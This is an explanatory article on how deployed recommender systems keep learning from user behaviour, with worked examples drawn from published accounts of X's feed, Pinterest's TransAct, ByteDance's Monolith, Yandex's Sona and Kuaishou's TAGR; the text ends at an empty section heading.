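# Online learning in deployed recommender systems

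## What it means for a recommender to keep learning

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as videos, songs, posts, adverts or suggested replies. Recommender systems choose what appears on YouTube's home page and in the For You feeds of TikTok and X, as well as many of the adverts people see online. Each relies on a machine-learning model that predicts how a given user will react to a given item. Engineers train the model on records of how people reacted in the past. Usually they stop training it before it goes into service, and train a replacement some time later. Some recommenders instead use online learning, in which the model keeps training while people use it, on whatever they have just watched, skipped, clicked or bought, and no person approves each change.

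It is hard to tell from the outside whether a recommender keeps learning, because a feed can react to a user's latest actions within seconds even if its model learns nothing. To see how, readers need to know roughly what a recommender computes.

### From millions of posts to one feed

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes code for its recommender, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes the steps. When a user opens the feed, the system fetches a record of what that user recently liked, answered and shared. It then gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts that a similarity search turns up among everyone else's. Filters throw out duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each post that is left, a model predicts the probability of fifteen different actions, from a like or a reply to a click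 on "not interested" or a report. A formula turns the probabilities into one number,

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

and, after some adjustments for variety, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The weights strongly affect the ranking. X added its working weights to the published code on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts forty times as much as liking it. If a like has a weight of 1, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a copied link scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 and ranks well above it. Other platforms divide the work similarly. Xia, Badani and colleagues (2023), in *TransAct*, describe a pipeline at the image-sharing site Pinterest that cuts billions of images to thousands,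 ranks those with a larger model and then adjusts the result to business requirements.

The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a recommender, most parameters belong to embeddings. An embedding is a list of parameters that represents one user, one item or something else with an ID, such as an author. Training tends to give similar embeddings to users who behave alike and to items that the same people like. According to xAI's *Phoenix*, the documentation of X's prediction model, the embedding tables for users, posts and authors take up 1.4 gigabytes in the small version that X released for anyone to run, while the ranking network takes up 3 megabytes.

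Training also needs labels, the right answers to compare predictions against. Users can state explicit preferences in a survey or a setting, but platforms rely far more on implicit labels, which the system records automatically from behaviour such as watching or skipping. One reason is volume. Xia and colleagues trained Pinterest's model on 3 billion examples from 177 million users, drawn from a few weeks of logs, which is far more than a survey could collect. Implicit labels also require no effort from users and cost the platform almost nothing beyond storage. Most arrive within seconds of the recommendation, though Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) note in *Monolith* that a purchase may come days after the user first saw the product.

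Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of what a user likes. Someone may watch a video to the end out of irritation, or while asleep. A missing response is even harder to interpret. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), who built a model that ranks adverts, note in *X-split Argus* that a user who did not click an advert may not have seen it. They therefore tried setting the label for a missing click slightly above zero, and the model's predictions improved. Buttons such as "block" and "report" fall between explicit and implicit feedback, because the user states something on purpose but X's system treats the statement as one more action to predict.

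### Four ways a feed can change

A user who notices a different feed today from yesterday's may be looking at any of these changes, or several together.

| Kind of change | What changes | Typical timescale | What comes before users feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History update | The record of behaviour that the model reads as input; its parameters stay fixed | Seconds | Nothing |
| Online learning | Parameters, continually, from the stream of new interactions | Minutes to an hour | An automatic copy of the new parameters to the servers that users reach |
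| Batch retraining | Parameters, from a stored set of data; a new version then replaces the old one | Hours to weeks | Usually a test on stored data |
| Formal redeployment | The model version in service, often with a new design | Weeks to months | A distinct decision to release it |

Pinterest's TransAct is a clear example of the history update. The model reads each user's last 100 actions. When a user saves or hides an image, a separate program logs the action at once, and the model takes it into account at the next request for the home page. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it responds to new actions only through its input. Even so, in a live experiment users saved 11% more images and hid 10% fewer than users whose ranking model had no such real-time record.

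When Xia and colleagues left the model fixed, however, the rise in saves shrank over two weeks, so Pinterest now retrains it from scratch twice a week. Ploshkin and colleagues fine-tune their advert model every day on the latest three days of targets. Because preparing data, training and deployment all take time, the model in service lags one to two days behind its newest training data. According to AI Engineer's *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (2025), an account of a talk by Devansh Tandon, YouTube engineers continue training a recommender built on Google's Gemini model on a scale of days and hours, while ordinary Gemini pre-training runs on a cycle of three to six months.

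Formal redeployment is slower because people want evidence first. Before Ploshkin and colleagues replaced the old design with theirs, they ran both side by side for seven days, each on 6% of traffic to the company's largest advertising surface. The new design brought 2.96% more clicks and 4.65% more value for advertisers at the same budget. A month after release, they ran the comparison in reverse to check that the gain had lasted.

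The clock does not settle every case. Some operators have shortened the batch route until a new version goes out every minute, as the textbook chapter OpenMLSys' *Model Update* notes, and at that point it looks from a distance just like online learning. The more useful test is whether a finished version exists that somebody, or some automatic check, can examine before it takes over. (Lawyers draw the line elsewhere: the EU's AI Act has its own test for when a changed system needs a fresh assessment.)

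### Three cooking videos

Suppose a user who has never shown interest in food watches three cooking videos, and ten minutes later their feed is full of cooking videos. Did the model learn?

A recommender that changes its suggestions after a user watches a few videos may not have learned anything from them. A model with fixed parameters can already have learned, from millions of other people, that someone who has just watched three cooking videos will probably watch a fourth. When three cooking videos appear in a user's history, the model can apply that pattern without updating its parameters. Xia and colleagues at Pinterest warn of a "rabbit hole effect" in which the model recommends more of whatever the user has just engaged with. They found that their model, TransAct, narrowed the range of broad interests on users' home pages by 2 to 3%. To counter this, they hid a random stretch of recent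 actions, up to 24 hours' worth, from the model during training.

The other possibility is that the three watches became training labels, training changed the embeddings of this user and those videos, and the new embeddings reached the servers within ten minutes. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, report copying newly trained embeddings to the live servers at intervals of minutes, so ten minutes is ample time. Both explanations can be true at once. X's model, for example, takes the user's recent history as input, and xAI also describes the production version as "trained continuously on real-time data".

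The prediction is f(θ, h, x), where θ stands for the parameters, h for the user's history and x for the candidate video. An outsider sees only the order of the resulting feed. A change in h or θ can produce the cooking feed, and so can a change in the pool of candidates, such as when a popular creator posts many recipes. A feed that changes within a second or two has almost certainly responded to history, since copying parameters takes longer, but a slower change could have any of these causes. Clearing the watch history is not a conclusive test. If the cooking videos disappear, the history was partly responsible for them, but the parameters may have changed too, and the user can't see what the same model is now showing other people.

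Someone with access to the model can find out in an afternoon whether it learned from the three videos. They can run the same saved input through the parameters from before and after the videos and compare the predictions. If the predictions differ, the model learned. X's public release, by contrast, can be used to show a ranking changing without learning. It contains a frozen copy of the model and a sample history of three posts that a user liked, about American football, basketball and ice hockey. Anyone can edit the history file, run the program again and get a different ranking from the same parameters.

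The distinction matters because the effects last for different lengths of time. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, make the same distinction for recommenders built from language-model agents. Information that such a system gathers during a conversation can influence the rest of that conversation, but the system needs it supplied again as context each time unless training incorporates it into the parameters. After that, it persists without the context.

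### One update by hand

The arithmetic of a single learning step fits on a few lines. Take the smallest possible model, with one parameter, a weight w. It predicts the probability that a user will watch a cooking video with the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

The weight starts at 0, so p = 0.5: the model gives even odds. The user watches. Write the label as y = 1 (a skip would be y = 0). Training needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was, and the usual choice, which Ploshkin and colleagues also use, is cross-entropy:

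loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For this model the slope of the loss with respect to w comes out as p − y, here 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The rule is to move the weight against the slope by a small fraction, the learning rate, here 0.1:

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05.

With w = 0.05, the model predicts 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)), or about 51.2%. If the user had skipped the video, the weight would have fallen to −0.05 and the prediction to about 48.8%. Two more watches would raise the prediction from 51.2% to 52.5% and then 53.7%, with each step slightly smaller than the last because the prediction error shrinks. These changes are small, but when a dozen videos have nearly equal scores, a difference of one percentage point can decide which of them a person sees.

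The calculation needed only a prediction and a logged event, so a computer can repeat it as fast as events come in, without asking the user about cooking.

With several users, the model can give each user and the video an embedding of just one number, and multiply the user's number by the video's before applying the logistic function. Ana's number is 1, Ben's is 0.8, Carla's is −1, and the new video starts at 0, so the model predicts 50% for all three. When Ana watches the video, the slope for the video's number is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5, and that number moves to 0.05. Ana's own number doesn't change on this step, because its slope is multiplied by the video's old value of 0. The prediction is now 51.2% for Ana, 51.0% for Ben, who hasn't watched it, and 48.8% for Carla, whose tastes are opposite to Ana's. A history update could not have changed Ben's or Carla's prediction, because Ana's history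 is an input only to her own predictions.

Real models have many more such channels. All users' predictions depend on the same network weights. Users' embeddings can also overlap. X's released model has one million rows for users and uses two hash functions to assign each user to rows. Because X has far more than a million users, unrelated users end up sharing rows, and training on one of them changes the embeddings of the others.

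*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) tests how much a single interaction can change a model's recommendations. The researchers trained four recommendation models on four datasets, covering music listening, visits to places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. They then deleted, inserted or altered one randomly chosen interaction of one user and retrained each model, with every source of randomness in training held fixed. The recommendation lists of all users changed, often drastically. The usual accuracy scores barely changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the effect. In one comparison, how often the item a user actually chose next appeared in the model's top ten differed by at most about a third of a percentage point.

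That result needs careful interpretation because the data sets had fewer than 5,000 users each and the researchers retrained whole models, so one altered example could slightly change every later step of training. A single online update to a model with hundreds of millions of users affects far less. The experiment does show that the extent of one person's influence has to be measured, and that the standard measurements can miss it.

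### Tastes that will not hold still

The main reason for a recommender to keep learning is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a user is likely to watch a clip of a football match on the evening of the match but unlikely to watch it a week later, even if the user's history is the same. A model that learned the relation last month is now wrong, even if it was trained well. Liu and colleagues write that a user's interest can change from one minute to the next, while the patterns in language and vision barely change over centuries. They conclude that a deployed model should learn from new feedback as close to real time as possible.

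Recommenders also need to keep learning because new videos and new users have no trained embeddings. OpenMLSys gives the example of a creator who makes a short video about a trending topic. If the system needs a day to learn where the video belongs, the trend may be over by then. Tandon gives the example of a new Taylor Swift music video, which YouTube has to be able to recommend within minutes or hours.

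Ploshkin and colleagues tested whether history updates, which tell the model what each user did a moment ago, could absorb the drift. They froze their model's parameters, kept the users' histories fresh, and measured the model's lead over the production system when the newest training data was zero to four days old. Even with fresh histories, the lead shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Over four days, that adds up to roughly a quarter of the new design's 0.81% improvement over its predecessor, measured on the same scale of prediction error. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer span. A model six months out of date lost 3.40 points of its measured gain, much more than was lost when the summaries of users' histories were out of date.

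This is good evidence for frequent training, but weaker evidence for training by the minute. Ploshkin and colleagues suspect that online updates would bring further gains, but they train daily, which may be often enough for adverts. The case for training by the minute is stronger for items that go stale in hours, such as news and short videos. The recommender may also cause some of the drift, since what people come to like depends partly on what it shows them.

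### Without a release decision

In the batch process that OpenMLSys describes, a training run ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. Engineers test the checkpoint on stored data and send copies to the servers if it passes. Otherwise, training continues. This procedure is often largely automatic, but it still gives engineers a chance to reject a checkpoint before it is deployed, a fixed version that the test results apply to, and an earlier version to go back to.

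Online learning makes a recommender harder to test and document. A seven-day comparison like the one for the advert model cannot vet a model that changes every minute, because the version running at the end of the week is some ten thousand updates removed from the one that began it. When X released the code of its new feed in January 2026, Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). Such notes can cover the design but hardly the parameters of a continuously trained model, and the copy that X released in May was a snapshot of a model that kept changing.

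Even after ordinary retraining on new data, it is unclear how much to trust an earlier evaluation. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) raise this question in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, where they observe that the standard way of evaluating recommenders gives only "snapshot performance". They propose measuring how well a type of model keeps old patterns and how quickly it learns new ones, which would at least describe how it tends to change.

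An online learner updates its model from interactions without a release decision in between. Its operator can still run automatic checks alongside the updates and use saved copies to roll back to an earlier version. Many batch pipelines also release new versions without human review, so the practical difference between the two approaches could be small. But it could also determine whether the operator catches a bad change before it reaches anyone or learns about it afterwards from the people affected.

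## How ByteDance's Monolith turns user actions into model updates

ByteDance engineers presented Monolith, a system they built to train recommenders while people use them, at a workshop in Seattle in September 2022. Liu and colleagues describe it in enough detail to trace how a single tap changes the model. The design is now four years old and ByteDance has published others since, but few companies have explained as thoroughly what online learning requires or what they gave up to make it fast.

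### From a tap to a training example

Suppose Ana, from the worked example above, opens a feed and likes a cooking video. When she opens the feed, a Monolith model server gathers the inputs for its predictions, called features, such as Ana's ID, the videos' IDs and her recent history. The server uses these features to rank the videos and also writes them to a queue, a running log that other programs read. Her like goes into a second queue.

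Training the model takes both records, because one holds the inputs and the other holds the label. A program called the joiner combines them. Records may arrive out of order, so every request carries a unique key, and the joiner matches the like to the features with the same key. It searches its memory first. If Ana waited a long time before tapping, the features will have moved to a slower store on disk, so the joiner looks there next.

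The saved features contain only the data available to the model when it ranked the videos. If the joiner instead looked up Ana's data after the like, her history would include the like, and the model would learn to predict an action from a record of that action.

The finished example goes into a third queue, where a training worker picks it up. The worker fetches the embeddings it needs from a group of machines called the training parameter servers. It runs the learning step from the previous section on a small batch of examples at a time, and the servers apply the resulting changes.

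So far nobody's feed has changed, because live predictions use parameters from a separate group of machines, the serving parameter servers. Monolith copies new parameters from the training servers to these machines on a schedule, and the time between copies is called the synchronisation interval. After the next copy, Ana's like can influence what Ben sees.

Another program saves the training examples to long-term storage. When engineers change a model's design, they train the new version on this stored data in a single pass, release it, and then continue training it from the live queue. Monolith therefore still uses batch training and formal redeployment, with online updates in between.

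### Labels that arrive late

Monolith's labels are implicit: a click, like or purchase makes a positive example, and a recommendation that drew no such action makes a negative one. It is hard to decide how long to wait for an action, since a purchase can come days after the recommendation. The joiner keeps features on disk so that they are still available then, but in the meantime the system must either train on the recommendation without knowing its final label or leave it out of training. Liu and colleagues do not say how long the joiner waits before it labels a recommendation negative.

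If the system waits a week to see whether a user makes a purchase, the model always trains on week-old data, but labeling the example negative right away creates a false negative when the user buys soon afterward.

One early answer was to model the delay itself. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) traces this approach to Olivier Chapelle, who borrowed it from the statistics of survival times. Let p be the probability that a user ever buys, and suppose that the delays of buyers follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The probability of having seen no purchase after time t is then

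(1 − p) + p × exp(−λt).

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but have not yet. The second term shrinks as time passes, so a long wait without a purchase is stronger evidence that someone will never buy than a short one. The method is awkward for a model that trains on each example once, as it arrives, because the evidence from an example without a purchase keeps changing.

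*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) describes a simpler method from Twitter. Twitter trained its advertising models continuously and released a new version every ten minutes. Its engineers had found that even a five-minute delay in updates could do serious damage, so they added every advert shown to a user to the training data at once as a negative example. If the user clicked later, they added the same example again as a positive.

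Take 1,000 adverts with a true click rate of 20%. The model trains on 1,000 negatives and 200 positives, so it learns a rate of 200/1,200, or 16.7%. In general, a true rate p produces a learned rate of b = p / (1 + p), and solving for p gives the correction:

p = b / (1 − b).

In the example, dividing 0.167 by 0.833 brings the prediction back to 20%. The model still learns the wrong rate, but the formula corrects each prediction before the system uses it.

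In a week-long live test on 1% of Twitter's traffic, the corrected model brought in 54% more revenue per thousand advert requests than an uncorrected one, and its click rate on adverts was 23% higher. The test ignored advertisers' budgets when choosing adverts, so the revenue gain might be smaller in ordinary service. Ktena and colleagues also tried another correction that had done equally well on stored data, with no sign of instability, but its training became unstable after two days of live use.

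The formula assumes that the clicks have already arrived. If an advert has run for ten minutes and most of its clicks take an hour, the model has trained on nearly all of its negatives but few of its positives, and dividing by 1 − b cannot make up for the missing positives. The formula also makes little difference for rare events, because the model learns a true rate of 1% as 0.99%. For purchases, the order in which labels arrive is therefore probably a bigger problem than the duplicates.

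Engineers are still working on how to handle delayed feedback. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) point out that Twitter's approach gives the model confirmed labels only for people who act. Their method, developed at Alibaba, also feeds in confirmed negatives and reweights the training loss to correct for the changed mix of examples. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) describes combining models that learn from fresh signals with models that learn from delayed ones. On the mobile feed of Twitch, a live-video site, the combination raised clicks, follows and likes by 1.12%. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with shops where a refund can later change a purchase's label from positive back to negative.

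### Discarding negatives and correcting for it

Most recommendations get no response. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) reports about 80 unclicked adverts (negatives) for every clicked one (positive) in a set of 300 billion examples from ByteDance's advertising. Storing and training on all of them takes a lot of storage and computation. The paper proves that when positives are rare, the error in what a model learns shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of positives, however many negatives there are. An operator can therefore discard most negatives with little loss of precision, provided the rest still greatly outnumber the positives.

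Monolith discards some negatives just after the joiner makes the training examples, according to a diagram by Liu and colleagues. This saves computation but makes the model's predictions too high. Suppose users click 100 out of 10,000 adverts, or 1%, and don't click the other 9,900. If the system keeps one negative in ten, the model trains on 100 positives and 990 negatives, and learns to predict a click rate of 100/1,090, or about 9.2%.

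The correction works on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Throwing away nine negatives in ten multiplies the odds of a click by ten, so it adds ln 10 to the log-odds. Adding ln 0.1, which is −2.3026, cancels this:

learned log-odds = ln(100/990) = −2.2925

corrected log-odds = −2.2925 − 2.3026 = −4.5951

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^4.5951) = 1%.

If the system keeps a share r of the negatives, it adds ln r to the predicted log odds. Liu and colleagues apply this correction when the model makes live predictions, not during training. Wang and colleagues keep more of the negatives that a preliminary model rated as likely clicks, because these are more informative for training. The share r then varies between examples, so the correction must vary too.

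A system that ranked videos by a single prediction could skip this step, because adding the same number to every video's log-odds doesn't change their order. The step matters when a system adds several predictions together, as X's formula does. If engineers had thinned out the negatives for clicks but not for reports, an uncorrected model would overestimate clicks tenfold without overestimating reports.

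### A row of its own for each ID

When Ana's example reaches the training servers, they have to look up her embedding. X's public model stores embeddings in a table where unrelated users share rows. When a model trains continuously, more IDs share each row over time, because new users and videos keep arriving while the table stays the same size. Liu and colleagues instead give each ID in the table its own row and let the table grow.

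Monolith stores embeddings using cuckoo hashing, which keeps two tables and uses hash functions to assign each ID one possible slot in each. If a new ID's slot in the first table is occupied, the new ID takes it and the old one moves to its slot in the second table, which may displace another ID. This continues until every ID has a slot. If the moves form a cycle, the system chooses new hash functions and reinserts the IDs. Finding an embedding takes at most two lookups.

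To measure the benefit of giving each ID its own row, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 25 million film ratings from the public MovieLens dataset. They repeated the training with IDs mapped to a smaller set, which left 7.7% fewer distinct user IDs and 2.9% fewer film IDs. The model with separate rows predicted ratings better from the first pass through the data onward. They found the same in a production recommender with live traffic, where the comparison model built each embedding by adding two shared ones.

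A table with a row for every ID would soon run out of memory. Some IDs may occur millions of times, but others occur fewer than ten times, which is too few to train a useful embedding. Monolith therefore adds an ID only after it has occurred a minimum number of times, which engineers set for each model, and a second filter randomly rejects some of the remaining IDs. If an ID stays inactive for a set period, its row expires.

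However often the servers copy parameters, the model can't learn anything specific to a new video until the video passes the admission threshold. Until then, it has to rely on other features, such as the video's creator. Expiry eventually removes Ana's embedding after she leaves the service for good, but the changes her behaviour made to the videos' embeddings and to the network remain.

### What Monolith copies each minute

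ByteDance's models were usually several terabytes in 2022. Copying a whole model to the serving machines would strain the network, and the machines would need twice the memory to hold the old and new versions together. The machines also have to keep answering requests during the update.

Embeddings make up most of the model, but only a small share of IDs appears in a few minutes of training data. Monolith therefore keeps a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed since the last copy and sends only those embeddings, at least every few minutes. The remaining parameters, the neural network's weights, are "dense", meaning that every prediction uses them all. They change much more slowly than the embeddings, so Monolith copies them once a day at a quiet time such as midnight. Liu and colleagues noticed no obvious loss from the delay.

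They estimate the traffic with an example. Suppose that 100,000 IDs change in a minute, and that each embedding consists of 1,024 numbers of four bytes. Each embedding then takes up about 4 kilobytes, and together they come to

100,000 × 4 KB ≈ 400 MB per minute.

The real volume may be far larger. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production model changed within ten minutes. In a five-terabyte model, that would be about 500 gigabytes, whereas the 2022 example implies 4 gigabytes over the same time. The two papers may concern very different models, but the 2022 figures were illustrative rather than measured. Yu and colleagues calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model, the size of one at ByteDance's rival Kuaishou, would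 take more than 26 minutes over a fast network. They propose doing part of the training on the serving machines, whose processors in ByteDance's data centres were never more than about 20% busy.

The split schedule also makes the model harder to test. By late evening, the serving machines combine embeddings from a minute ago with network weights from the night before. The training servers never held that combination, so testing their current model doesn't quite test the one people are using.

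### What faster updates gained

Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if it predicts 9.2% when the true rate is 1%.

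The Monolith team's first test used a week of public advert data from the advertising company Criteo. They batch-trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 slices in order of time. For each slice, they copied the latest parameters to a serving model, measured that model's AUC on the slice, and only then used the slice for training. The model was therefore always tested on data newer than anything it had been trained on. For comparison, they also tested the original batch-trained model on the same slices without training it further.

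| Synchronisation interval | Average AUC with online training | Average AUC of the batch model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

These differences are small, but Wang and colleagues remark that on ByteDance's advertising data an AUC gain of 0.0005 (0.05 percentage points) usually brings in significant revenue. By that standard, moving from batch training to five-hourly updates is worthwhile, as is moving from five-hourly to hourly updates. Halving the interval again, to 30 minutes, added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they tested nothing under half an hour on this data, and the gains were already levelling off. The batch model was also easy to beat because it went without training for up to two days. A batch model retrained every night would have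 trailed by less.

Outside experiments, an operator can also test the model on each new slice of live data before training on it, and raise an alarm when accuracy falls. But this test checks only whether the model predicts what people do next, so if somebody floods a platform with fake clicks, a model that has learned to predict them will score well.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues compared online and batch training on one of ByteDance's live advertising models for seven days. Online training improved AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1%, depending on the day. On the Criteo data, the gain over batch training had been about 0.5% at best. They do not explain why the gains differ so much. They also do not report the live batch model's AUC, how old that model was or how much traffic each version received. If its AUC had been 80%, a 14% improvement would have raised it above 91%, which would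 be remarkably high for click prediction.

A very stale batch model might account for part of the gap. The live test might also contribute, because each model's accuracy is measured on the adverts that model chose. Ktena and colleagues dealt with the second problem at Twitter by scoring all their models on the same traffic. Liu and colleagues do not mention doing so.

Other work at ByteDance supports the direction of the result, though not its size. Yu and colleagues replayed a large record of the company's traffic and saw accuracy drop steadily between updates and recover sharply after each one. *Primus* (Shan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance training system that mixes stored and live data. When the team applied this mixed training to four models, advertising revenue rose by 0.4% to 2.4%. Percentage changes in revenue and AUC aren't comparable, but a gain of a percent or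 two is a more believable guide to what fresher training earns.

### One saved copy a day

Systems of this size usually guard against machine failures by saving snapshots, or checkpoints, from which a replacement machine can start. Snapshots of several terabytes take up memory and disk capacity, and Liu and colleagues expected to need them often because the parameters changed by the minute. But when they tried saving once a day, they found almost no loss of accuracy.

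Liu and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If a model is spread over 1,000 machines and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses up to a day's updates for 15,000 of them. The paper gives this as 0.01% of daily users, but it is 0.1% on the day of the failure, or 0.01% a day averaged over the ten days. The conclusion still holds, because very few users are affected and the model soon relearns what it lost.

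The calculation covers random breakdowns, which affect one machine at a time, but bad training data would affect every machine. Suppose a fault in the app starts logging skips as likes at three in the afternoon, and an engineer notices at six. The mislabelled examples would have begun to change people's feeds within minutes. Restoring a snapshot from midnight would remove three hours of bad updates, but also fifteen hours of good ones. If nobody noticed until the next morning, the latest snapshot would contain the bad updates too, and Liu and colleagues do not say how many older snapshots ByteDance keeps.

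Undoing a mistake by restoring the midnight snapshot can erase most of a day's learning. Engineers could do better by then retraining on the stored examples, minus the faulty ones, but users would get either the damaged model or an old one in the meantime. The minute-by-minute copying doesn't help much because it sends only recently changed embeddings, while a rollback has to restore every embedding that has changed since midnight. In this design a mistake can reach users in minutes, and Liu and colleagues describe no test that new parameters must pass first.

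Daily snapshots also make it harder to investigate past recommendations. If the servers copy parameters every minute, the model goes through 1,440 versions a day, and ByteDance saves one. Someone who wants to know why a user saw a certain video at three o'clock can't simply load the model that chose it.

### ByteDance after 2022

Liu and colleagues name one product that uses Monolith: BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service that ByteDance sells to other businesses. This alone does not show how TikTok's feed runs today. Monolith was also only one of the company's tools. In the talk slides *ByteDance Primus*, 徐 (2023) lists it beside TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used open-source machine learning frameworks.

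ByteDance has kept the approach, at least for Douyin, its short-video app for China. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (Bin, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the first stage of Douyin's recommender, which picks thousands of candidates from billions of videos. Older versions sorted videos into an index that took one to two hours to rebuild, so it couldn't reflect new trends until the next rebuild. The new version learns from the live data stream, continuously assigns videos to groups and releases an updated model every five to ten minutes. It has replaced all of Douyin's major systems for this stage.

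The new model ran into a problem that Monolith's engineers do not report. It improved Douyin's results at first, then slowly got worse. Part of its training rule tied each video to its current group, even though the kind of video each group stood for shifted from day to day. The old index was subject to the same decay, but each rebuild repaired it. Bin and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training rule so that videos could move first and the groups followed. Their experience suggests that regular retraining from scratch can remove faults that engineers have never noticed, and that a model loses this protection if it is only ever updated continuously.

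Some of Monolith's components have also changed. *LONGER* (2025) describes a ByteDance training system that has no separate parameter servers and updates embeddings and network weights together. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that still uses a parameter server, which continuously updates an entry for each advert. The system rebuilds its searchable index from those entries at intervals of minutes, and its model serves hundreds of millions of people a day. The published accounts of these newer designs cover Douyin and advertising, and don't show what runs TikTok's For You feed.

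## Recommenders of 2025 and 2026 that update within minutes

Three newer systems update about as fast as Monolith but learn in different ways. Sona, a music recommender from the Russian internet company Yandex, learns from listening sessions. TAGR, which picks live-stream adverts for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, also learns from scores that a second model gives to its suggestions. LiveUpdate, from Hong Kong Baptist University and ByteDance, trains on the same machines that serve recommendations. Only TAGR is in full production use. Yandex has tested Sona on some of its users, and LiveUpdate has run only on a test cluster.

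### Sona: listening sessions as training samples

The *SONA Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model for My Vibe, a personal stream on the subscription service Yandex Music. Yandex tested the model on smart speakers, where people can start the stream without naming an artist or a mood. Its input is up to 8,192 of a listener's past plays, skips and likes. One part of the model generates candidate tracks and another ranks them.

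Yandex's Sona groups a listener's events into a session, which ends after a few idle minutes, and allows at least 15 minutes for late records to arrive. It then turns the session into training samples. Monolith saves the features the model used, but Sona saves only the time when the model read the listener's history, and later rebuilds the history up to that time. Every ten minutes, the training program uploads a new copy of the model and the servers fetch it. But the median delay between an event, such as a like, and a model trained on it going live is 45 minutes, and for 99% of events it is at most an hour.

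Sona's ranking part learns to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which Yandex refreshes once a day. Within the hour, new sessions can change which tracks Sona generates, but the scores it imitates come from the same teacher until the next refresh. Yandex could test each new teacher before using it, much as in batch retraining, but the report doesn't mention such a test.

Yandex also uses the same stream of events to train candidate variants of the model, each with its own filters and definition of a session. It can therefore compare a candidate with the current model when both are equally up to date.

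In the final live test, 15% of users got Sona for seven days and another 15% kept the existing system. Sona raised the number of active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. Yandex has still not released Sona to everyone. The team wants a test lasting several months. It has also found that Sona recommends from a smaller part of the catalogue than the existing system does, and a week is too short to tell whether listeners tire of the narrower selection.

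### TAGR: a generator and a model that scores it

A live-stream advert can change while it is running, when the seller moves on to another product. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each stream a short code for its current scene and products, and recomputes the code every minute. A generator predicts the codes of streams that a user is likely to enter. Kuaishou uses TAGR to pick candidate streams, which other models then filter and rank, in an advertising system with more than 400 million daily users.

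Recomputing a stream's code changes the label that the generator learns to predict for that stream and the index that maps codes back to streams. It does not itself change the generator's parameters, which the system trains continuously on new feedback. Ye and colleagues say only that the system copies these parameters to the servers "periodically", so one minute is not the synchronisation interval.

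Most training steps teach the generator to predict which stream the user entered next. Every 200 steps, a burst of reward tuning interrupts them. The generator proposes 20 candidates for a request, the system scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. One score measures how close a candidate is to the stream that the user really entered. The other comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from the same data stream. It predicts the chance that the user enters and a revenue score between 0 and 1, and combines them:

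reward = chance of entry + 0.2 × revenue score.

Suppose TAGR compares three streams, which the user need not have seen. Stream A has a 30% chance that the user will enter it and a revenue score of 0.2, so its reward is 0.34. Stream B has a 25% chance and a score of 0.9, for a reward of 0.43, and stream C has a 10% chance and a score of 0.5, for a reward of 0.20. TAGR subtracts the group's average reward (0.323) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.095), which gives +0.18 for A, +1.13 for B and −1.30 for C. Training therefore favours B most, although the user is more likely to enter A.

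Kuaishou compared TAGR with its older candidate system for several weeks on 10% of traffic, which covered more than 40 million users. With TAGR, users who saw an advert entered the stream 8.5% more often and clicked the shopping cart 7.4% more often, and revenue rose by 16.1%. A version without reward tuning raised revenue by 13.5%, so the tuning added 2.6 percentage points.

### What a learned reward changes

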